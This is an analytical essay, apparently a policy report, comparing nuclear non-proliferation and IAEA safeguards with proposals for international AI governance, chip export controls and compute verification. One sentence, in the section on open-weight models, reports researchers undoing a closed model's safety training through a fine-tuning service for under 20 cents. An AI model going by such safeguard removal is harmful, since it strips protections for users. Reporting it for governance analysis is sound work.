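The United States had offered a far more ambitious exchange in 1946. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international ownership, it would have handed over its bombs and plants in phases. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN that June, changed the plan considerably. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he returned mining and refining to private industry, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and proposed removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block a penalty.

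His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed secret information at the start, while the United States gave up little until later and could withdraw with little loss. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko answered within days with a plan that reversed the order. All states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

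Baruch concentrated on the veto, which was probably of little practical value to either side. If the agreement broke down, the only real sanction was a threat of war, and a UN vote would not have settled whether to fight. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for any of several reasons, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. In a passage Robichaud quotes, Gromyko wrote four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

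In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, proposed a gentler sequence. It would start with the exchange of basic research, move on to inspections and a gradual sharing of practical knowledge, and end with converting American bombs to peaceful uses. The Soviet Union would have gained something at every stage. It is impossible to know whether Stalin would have accepted, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case.

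The NPT required much less. No country had to surrender a bomb it already had, and the two superpowers were on the same side of the bargain. The RAND study *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025), by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the treaty with the Baruch Plan. As Hatz summarises it, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, whereas the NPT became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop further spread. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" would mean.

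This is a serious problem for most of the AI proposals. They borrow the form of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many would restrict China, one of the two leading AI powers. In that respect they are closer to the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have restricted the Soviet Union.

### Suppliers organise after India's test

India never joined the NPT. In May 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that it had kept that promise.

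The test exposed a gap in Article III. The treaty required safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling bomb material, but left exporters to decide what that included. In 1974 they agreed on a "trigger list" of items whose sale would require IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting governments first known as the London Club, also began drafting common guidelines for sensitive sales. The guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into national law, so a company that ignores them can face prosecution at home.

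Robichaud regards this as the point when the NPT stopped being a "white picket fence", a signal more than a barrier. The CIA had listed ten countries that might acquire nuclear weapons after India. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Supplier controls were only part of the reason, since alliances, sanctions and changes of government also contributed. The controls also had gaps. Until 1992, the group's members could sell to a country that accepted safeguards only on the purchased item and kept other plants closed to inspectors. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its rules. India got civilian trade without giving up its weapons, which weakens the case for the bargain that other countries had accepted.

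Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way around the suppliers. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took centrifuge designs and the names of component makers back to Pakistan, which bought many of the parts piecemeal from Western firms. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using middlemen in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. The network collapsed after October 2003, when officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya then handed over a bomb design that the network had also sold it.

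Robichaud thinks export controls held up surprisingly well against Khan. Libya never came close to a bomb, and buying parts in secret was slow and expensive. However, Khan's network traded for well over a decade, and Iran's enrichment programme grew out of its designs. The controls delayed proliferation, and how much the delay helped depended on what other governments did in that time.

### Whether civilian aid spreads weapons

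Khan's designs came from a civilian enrichment company, and India's plutonium came from a civilian research reactor. If such cases are typical, sharing civilian technology as Article IV promises undermines the commitment in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons. Two political scientists have tested this statistically and reached different conclusions.

Matthew Fuhrmann, in a 2009 article and the book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year on how much cooperation they had received and whether they then started a weapons programme or acquired a weapon. He used regression to adjust for other likely causes, such as industrial capacity and military disputes. Countries that had received more civilian aid were more likely to start a programme and more likely to acquire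 a weapon, especially if they also faced a security threat. He argues that aid provides training and makes a bomb cheaper, so a government that feels threatened is more tempted to build one.

Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that power programmes make a bomb technically easier, but argues that they also attract attention from foreign intelligence services, so a secret weapons project is more likely to be discovered. A country that depends on imported reactors and fuel also has more to lose from sanctions. The raw counts are at least consistent with this. Of the roughly thirty countries that run nuclear power stations, seven have the bomb, and Israel and North Korea have the bomb without any nuclear power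 stations.

Both findings could be right, because Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. A research reactor like India's counts as aid in Fuhrmann's data, but is not by itself a power programme. Some of the association Fuhrmann found may also exist because governments that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for reactors and training. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so the results for acquisition rest on very few cases.

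In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig looked only at the most sensitive help, such as bomb designs, bomb material and plants for making it, and found that countries receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Selling a country a power reactor that runs on imported fuel seems considerably safer than teaching it to enrich uranium. Anyone designing a similar exchange for AI would face the same choice between supplying the service and supplying the means of producing it.

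### The complaint about five permanent exceptions

Indian officials have called the NPT "nuclear apartheid" because it gives lasting privileges to countries that tested a bomb before 1967. Any amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five of those countries, so each of the five can veto a change to its own status. The states without nuclear weapons once had some bargaining power, because members had to decide on the treaty's future after 25 years. In May 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

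The treaty's members still meet every five years to review how it is working, but the conference can adopt a document only by consensus. The 2026 conference ended without one, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had failed too. Perry World House describes nuclear-armed states investing in deterrence instead of cooperation: France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal, and China's is growing.

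The armed states can point to a large reduction in nuclear weapons, from about 57,000 held by the United States and the Soviet Union when the Cold War ended to roughly 12,000 worldwide today. But those cuts came mainly from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty limiting their long-range forces has expired. Many unarmed states lost patience and in 2017 adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

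Even so, almost every country remains in the NPT, partly because unarmed states benefit from each other's promises not to build nuclear weapons. Brazil and Argentina, for example, protect each other this way, however badly the five recognised nuclear-weapon states behave. Robichaud notes that regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, such as the one that all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined, helped neighbours reassure each other and avoid costly arms races. This benefit might not exist for AI, because a government has obvious reasons to fear a neighbour's bomb but may see a neighbour's AI industry mostly as competition.

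### Three versions for AI

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, modelled *Chips for Peace* (2024) on Eisenhower's 1953 speech. He suggests that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting these efforts. The threat of exclusion would hold the group together. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to make them.

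*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a version of this bargain called NPT+, in which a small club of powers keeps the most advanced AI, agrees on norms for using it, and compensates everyone else. Countries outside the club might use the technology through an interface on the developers' servers without holding the model.

The third proposal, from Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), pairs an International AI Agency, which would set and monitor standards, with a Secure Chips Agreement. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This applies the export rule in Article III of the NPT to chips instead of uranium.

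| Proposal | What members give up | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear weapons, except for the five | Civilian nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament talks and, for some, protection |
| Chips for Peace | Freedom to develop frontier AI without common safety rules | Subsidised models, computing capacity, training or cash |
| NPT+ | The most advanced AI itself, for countries outside the club | Economic benefits and access through an interface |
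| Secure Chips Agreement | Freedom to train frontier models without approved regulation | The right to import advanced chips in quantity |

NPT+ divides countries into those that may have the technology and those that may not. Belfield would let any country that meets the agency's standards import the chips for frontier AI. O'Keefe would open his group to most states willing to accept its commitments, but he leaves undecided whether it should admit only democracies. Both schemes are easier to defend as fair than a closed club, at least if non-democracies can join. Their success would depend on the quality of the safety rules, because the exchange fails if a state follows the rules and still builds something dangerous.

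Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking have one to three. He and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so controls could leave ordinary electronics alone. Bomb-grade uranium lasts indefinitely, but chips go out of date within a few years, so a supplier can keep some influence over a customer by withholding the next generation.

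His argument assumes that frontier AI will keep needing more computing power. He acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would make the scheme much less attractive. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took relatively little training compute is evidence of such improvements. Chips would still matter for running models at scale, but a country might need fewer of them to train one.

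O'Keefe worries more about what happens when a member leaves, because it could keep any chips and model weights the group had given it. He therefore wants benefits that are generous enough to attract members but of little use to a defector. The Acheson-Lilienthal board faced a similar problem but proposed almost the opposite, spreading reactors and plants among countries so that each would have a fair share if the system collapsed. This would reassure a country that feared being left behind, but it would also leave every defector well equipped.

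Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with their own model. Excluded countries would resent the economic cost, companies inside the club would want to sell to them, and powerful states would be tempted to overlook violations by friends. They add that support for controls tends to weaken as the danger recedes. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced the strict export-control body CoCom with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Partial controls might even make matters worse if a state with less computing power skimped on safety to keep up.

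Emery-Xu and colleagues' most useful test is whether countries still have an incentive to keep racing. Once a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back, another warhead adds little, and this helped Washington and Moscow agree to limits. The strategic advantage from AI might level off similarly if developers learn to make one class of systems reliably safe and other designs offer only modest gains. In that case, a club could be enough. If a more powerful system always promises a large advantage at some extra risk, reducing the number of competitors only postpones disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe, writing three years earlier, saw no obvious plateau in AI's strategic value. Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the only multilateral approach to militarily powerful technology with a strong precedent, because the great powers have to give up so little.

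### Chip controls in practice

The United States has partly played the supplier's role since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the controls worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Under the rule, close allies could buy freely, most countries faced limits, and China, Russia and a few others could buy almost nothing. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some version of the tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and for offering chips in deals with countries that might otherwise lean towards China.

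Smugglers have evaded the controls much as Khan evaded nuclear ones. Belfield judged in 2024 that diversion was relatively small, whereas Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until the US Department of Justice broke it up. At around $30,000 a chip, that is some 5,000 chips. That many would be valuable to a laboratory, but leading developers train on clusters many times that size. Prosecutors find only some of the networks, however. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believes computers containing his company's chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

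A Chinese company that can rent chips abroad does not have to smuggle them. Renting chips this way has no real nuclear counterpart. A utility can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, but someone still has to ship the enriched uranium, which inspectors can count. A laboratory that rents a data centre in another country receives only a digital file. A US rule restricting this practice took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* that exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

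Early evidence suggests that losing overseas access could slow Chinese AI development. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. The forecast comes from people with an interest in the outcome, and it describes only a delay. Losing access would also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. But a delay could matter for an NPT-style exchange, because Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories are leading suppliers of open-weight models, which compete with anything an American-led group could offer.

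### What to offer when models are free

A country that can download a capable AI model for free has little reason to accept intrusive rules in exchange for access to a slightly better one. Publishing a model's weights is a form of proliferation, and there is no shipment to intercept. Anyone can download the model, including states and groups that would never qualify for an export licence, and the developer cannot take it back. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that ordinary users could run compressed versions on their own computers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled leading closed systems despite American chip controls.

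The nuclear suppliers could restrict trade because both superpowers wanted to, despite their hostility. China, by contrast, has made openness on AI part of its diplomacy. In July 2025, two months after the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI governance in Shanghai and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. An American-led group would have to compete with that offer. Horowitz and Kahn add that governments will have much less reason to want controlled chips if open models just behind the frontier are good enough for most business and military purposes.

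They may underestimate the demand for computing power. A free model still needs hardware, and a government that wants to run thousands of AI agents, or serve a whole population, needs a lot of it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions with suitable chips in only 30 countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Being able to run someone else's model cheaply is also much less than being able to train one for local languages and institutions. Many countries would therefore still value chips, electricity and engineering help, even if the models were free.

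Gomes opposes restricting open models without a supervised alternative. He expects users would turn to informal channels and to foreign providers not subject to Western rules, where nobody could observe them. He also notes that closed models can be tampered with. In one experiment he cites, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to undo the safety training of one of its closed models with ten training examples, for under 20 cents. Still, a developer can shut down a customisation service, which is not possible with a model that has already been published.

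Another option is to sell the results of AI instead of the capacity to build it. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends helping other countries develop and use AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power. This is like supplying reactor fuel so that a customer doesn't need an enrichment plant, and on Kroenig's evidence it is the safer kind of help. The offer could also include protection. A government that fears AI-assisted attacks might accept considerable oversight in return for early access to models that can find flaws in its systems. Such access would be closer than cheap chatbots to the security guarantees that kept many allies from building nuclear weapons.

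O'Keefe wants benefits that the group can withdraw from a defector, but that makes all these services risky to depend on. The American export order of June 2026 cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whatever they had done. Nuclear customers have long feared losing their fuel supply in the same way, and some governments cite this as a reason to enrich their own uranium. The IAEA responded by setting up a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2019 and can supply a member whose normal deliveries have stopped for political reasons. A similar reserve for AI would need data centres and up-to-date models that no single government could switch off, and whoever ran it would have to protect the weights from theft.

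## Inspecting nuclear material and accounting for AI chips

A supplier that provides reactors or chips in exchange for a promise of restraint has to check whether the customer is keeping it. The IAEA checks nuclear material through safeguards, a system of accounts, monitoring and inspections that took its basic form in the early 1970s. Researchers have designed an equivalent for AI chips. They can copy much of the bookkeeping, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given capability.

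### From a declaration to a conclusion

Each NPT member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The government first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, ore mills and some waste sites. It also describes each facility's layout, which inspectors check against the building during and after construction. Operators record what enters and leaves each accounting zone, which the IAEA calls a material balance area.

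*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that a declaration is useful even if the government lies, because the government then has to lie in detail. For example, Syria told inspectors that it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA later concluded that a building Israel had bombed in Syria was very likely an undeclared reactor.

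At the end of an accounting period, the operator takes stock of everything in the zone. The Department of Energy gives the sum in its glossary:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 500 fuel assemblies, receives 60 and ships out 40. It should hold 520, so if inspectors count 519, either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing. At a plant that processes powders or liquids, the recorded and measured amounts almost never match exactly, because every measurement is slightly inaccurate and some material stays behind in the equipment.

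To decide how large a discrepancy matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity". The IAEA defines this in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount of material for which nobody can exclude the possibility of making a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing. Critics whom Baker cites think they are too high, and that a bomb might need only a half to an eighth as much. The agency also estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, assuming the rest of the weapon was ready:

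| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Oxides and other compounds of either | The same | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors visit more often where this time is short, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. If a container's seal is intact and the camera shows nobody opening it, the last count is still valid and inspectors don't have to repeat it.

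During a visit, inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They check many containers quickly to detect a large loss from a few of them, and a random selection very precisely to detect small losses from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. If it finds a discrepancy, it asks the government for an explanation and may measure again or request wider access. Inspections have worked at least once against a determined government. Soon after North Korea accepted safeguards, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted.

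In 2024, the agency's staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). From this work, the agency draws a conclusion for each country. For a country with only the basic agreement, it can conclude at most that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

### The limits of measurement

If a hypothetical reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The plant could lose enough plutonium for several bombs without the annual balance looking unusual.

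Detection is harder if 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, which is how such errors are usually stated. If the inspectors want to catch 95 per cent of real losses and accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, the smallest loss they can detect is about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 263 kilograms or 33 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms with the same confidence, they would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of the plant's annual throughput.

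More frequent balances make sudden losses easier to detect. If the plant draws up a balance every month, each one covers about 667 kilograms and the error falls to 6.7 kilograms, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 22 kilograms in a single month. Slow losses are harder to detect. Random errors partly cancel over twelve months and add up to only about 23 kilograms, but an instrument that always reads 1 per cent too low errs in the same direction every month, so its errors still total 80 kilograms over the year.

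The IAEA therefore combines the accounts with other evidence. Japan and the agency jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, according to a June 2026 statement by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, and a new fuel factory will have unattended instruments that transmit their measurements. Seals, cameras and checks on a building's design can also directly reveal that material has been removed, even if the accounts don't show it.

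Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. That is a good record for a system with such large measurement errors, but it may also mean that governments wanting a bomb preferred to build plants that inspectors didn't know about.

### Iraq's undeclared plants

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered that it had nearly made nuclear weapons. Parts of the secret programme had operated in buildings next to those the IAEA regularly inspected. Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but never did. The IAEA could therefore account correctly for the material Iraq had declared and still miss its weapons programme.

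The negotiators of the standard agreement did not design it to find secret plants. Baker collects several explanations from specialists, though he notes that the specialists offer little evidence. They suggest that negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to detect and report such plants, and thought most countries would find it too difficult to build a whole fuel cycle of their own. They also suggest that governments would not have let inspectors roam freely, and that the agency had no good way to search anyway. Iraq showed that the first assumption was wrong, and by 1991 technical progress had weakened some of the others.

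The IAEA began by using existing powers it had neglected. One was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory checks the cloth for stray particles of nuclear material. In 1993 the agency started a wider reform called Programme 93+2, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a second agreement between each state and the agency.

A state with an Additional Protocol must also report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. They need to give only two hours' notice at facilities they already inspect.

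Inspectors still have to know where to look. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. It investigated in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because intelligence agencies had tipped it off, and in Iraq after a war. The agency contributes its own evidence, which other governments can trust more than a rival's intelligence report. In Iran, for example, samples from three suspected sites all contained particles of processed uranium, which the government struggled to explain.

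The protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had one in force by June 2025, according to the IAEA. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use only if the state has both agreements. It first did so in 1999. The IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 states for 2024, and the EU (2026) gives the same number for 2025, with evaluations of another 63 still under way. The IAEA therefore could not yet rule out secret nuclear work in nearly half of the states under the stronger system. An unfinished evaluation does not imply suspicion, since the agency often takes years to resolve its questions.

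Even basic accounting depends on access. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors could no longer check the country's declared stock of highly enriched uranium. At the end of July, the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of such uranium within a month, so a check was already overdue (IAEA 2026). The EU notes that the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material at several of the facilities.

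### An objection about software

Critics of "an IAEA for AI" doubt that inspectors would have anything to measure. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, also sees a political obstacle. He argues that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of, and that nobody has established how AI would cause a catastrophe as clearly as for nuclear weapons. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises the practical objection that AI is intangible and therefore difficult to safeguard as the IAEA safeguards nuclear material. Inspectors can seal a drum of plutonium oxide, but they cannot secure a model in the same way because a developer can copy it without altering the original. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also conclude that the two technologies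 are too different for the nuclear model to work.

Baker's answer, published two months before Stewart's article, was to inspect the hardware. He accepts that algorithms and data are harder to track than chips, and that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model for verifying software. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues develop the same idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that compute is a good target for regulation because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, regulators can count it, and very few companies make the chips.

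This is a good answer for large-scale training, but a much weaker one once training has finished, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. A count of chips also can't show whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear monitoring, in which experts check physical measurements against objective standards, with AI, where no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes in advance. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, but they do not yet have evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. Chip inspectors might therefore establish that a laboratory had trained a very large model, but someone else would have to test whether it was dangerous.

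### A balance sheet for chips

Baker describes how chip accounting could work under a hypothetical treaty. Each government would ensure that advanced AI chips had a unique identifier and certain design features. It would also tell an international body where the chips and the machines that make them were located. Chips of data-centre quality would have to stay in declared factories, data centres, warehouses or disposal sites, except for limited periods in transit.

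The nuclear formula then works unchanged. Suppose a country opens the year with 800,000 chips, makes or imports 300,000, and exports or scraps 100,000. It should have 1,000,000 left. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate items and can be counted without the 1 per cent error at the plutonium plant. The difference between the expected and actual totals should be exactly zero.

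Accounting for AI chips would begin at the factory. Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines to record output, checking the factory's purchases of materials, and monitoring its gates. Gate monitoring has a Cold War precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union each sent about 30 people to live near the other's missile assembly plants and check what left, without going inside.

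At a data centre, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the declared list and ask the operator to produce those chips. The number of checks they need depends on how many missing chips would matter. Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for chips, but one can be estimated. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A developer would therefore need around 32,000 H100s to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in that time.

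If 32,000 chips were missing from a declared million, each random check would have a 3.2 per cent chance of landing on one of them. The chance of finding at least one missing chip in *n* checks is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.032)^n

Seventy-one checks, a few days' work, are enough for a 90 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that inspectors can tell whether a chip is the one on the list, so the identifiers have to be hard to counterfeit.

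Undeclared data centres would be a harder problem, as undeclared plants were in Iraq. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can find some distance away, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors would depend on satellite images, suppliers' sales records and tips from intelligence agencies, and would then visit suspect sites. A data centre with 32,000 advanced chips is conspicuous because it needs tens of megawatts of power and a lot of cooling, but it may look much like one doing ordinary commercial work.

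Governments and companies would also worry about cost and spying. In 2023, Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than what states accept for nuclear safeguards, on which the IAEA planned to spend about $150 million in 2022. Companies have since built far more data centres. On spying, he cites a 1998 IAEA history that reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. But a data centre may hold the weights of a model worth billions, and a thief could copy them, which is impossible with a fuel rod, so inspectors would need methods that never expose the weights.

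### Checking what the chips do

Nuclear inspectors often don't need to monitor how people use nuclear material, because if plutonium is still in its sealed container, nobody has made it into a bomb. An AI chip can forecast the weather or train a banned model without leaving its rack, so inspectors would also have to check how people use it.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) presents the best-known design for doing so. A chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would later collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the snapshots matched the record. They could then see whether the developer had followed the agreed rules, for instance on the size of the run. Belfield describes a simpler check,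 in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is being used for.

Others would build limits into the chips themselves. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list eleven mechanisms, including caps on a chip's total operations, licences that the owner must renew, and chips that can connect only to a fixed set of others. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and the scheme is meant to make such a halt enforceable. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that the overall architecture is sound but concede that some parts are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

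Some of the components already exist. Nvidia's H100 contains a cryptographic key that lets it prove its identity, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed optional software to indicate which country a chip is in. Such features help owners who want to know where their chips are, but inspection is much more demanding because inspectors have to assume that the owner may be uncooperative.

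| Step | Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | State of the AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Facilities and material | Chips, data centres and chip-making machines | Manufacturers can identify chips; no international registry |
| Balance | Kilograms in and out | Chips made, traded and scrapped | Simple arithmetic; no agreed accounts |
| Monitoring between visits | Seals and cameras | Seals, cameras and tamper-evident chips | Ordinary seals and cameras exist; special chip features are mostly designs |
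| Inspection | Counting, weighing and sampling | Random checks of identifiers | Feasible with existing methods; no inspectorate has the authority |
| Checking use | Mostly unnecessary if the material is still there | Training records, snapshots and puzzles | Research designs |
| Finding secret sites | Tips, satellites and environmental samples | Tips, satellites and sales records | Intelligence agencies have the tools; nothing replaces environmental samples |

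Existing law does little to fill these gaps. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report large training runs and data centres, but it is no longer in force. Export licences control where chips go, but usually not what their owners use them for.

Baker suggests starting with a limited inspection system and expanding it, as the IAEA did. The IAEA started with research reactors, extended safeguards to all declared facilities during the 1960s, and only later looked for undeclared ones. It could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but those that each state had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. An AI agreement would need to be easier to change, because its most important number would quickly go out of date.

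### What better algorithms do to a compute limit

The IAEA can keep the same significant quantities for decades, but a compute limit becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years at that rate, a 36-fold reduction. The chip numbers below again assume a 90-day run on H100s.

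| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 25 |

The later rows are very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which is earlier and uses different data, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years, or around 4,000 chips. Newer chips also do more work than the H100, which would further reduce the number of chips needed.

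A limit fixed at 10^26 operations would soon miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. Regulators could lower it, but inspectors would then have to detect smaller losses of chips. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 890 chips are missing from a million, they would need about 2,600 random checks instead of 71. They would also have many more places to watch, because 890 chips fit in little more than a hundred servers. The smuggling network that US prosecutors broke up in 2025 had moved about 5,000 chips, which is too few for the original training run but more than enough to reach the same capability two years later.

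Most of Anthropic's recent models fell below that limit, which fits this pattern. Kaplan disclosed this in the December 2026 article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so a regulator that relied on such estimates could misjudge which models had crossed a limit.

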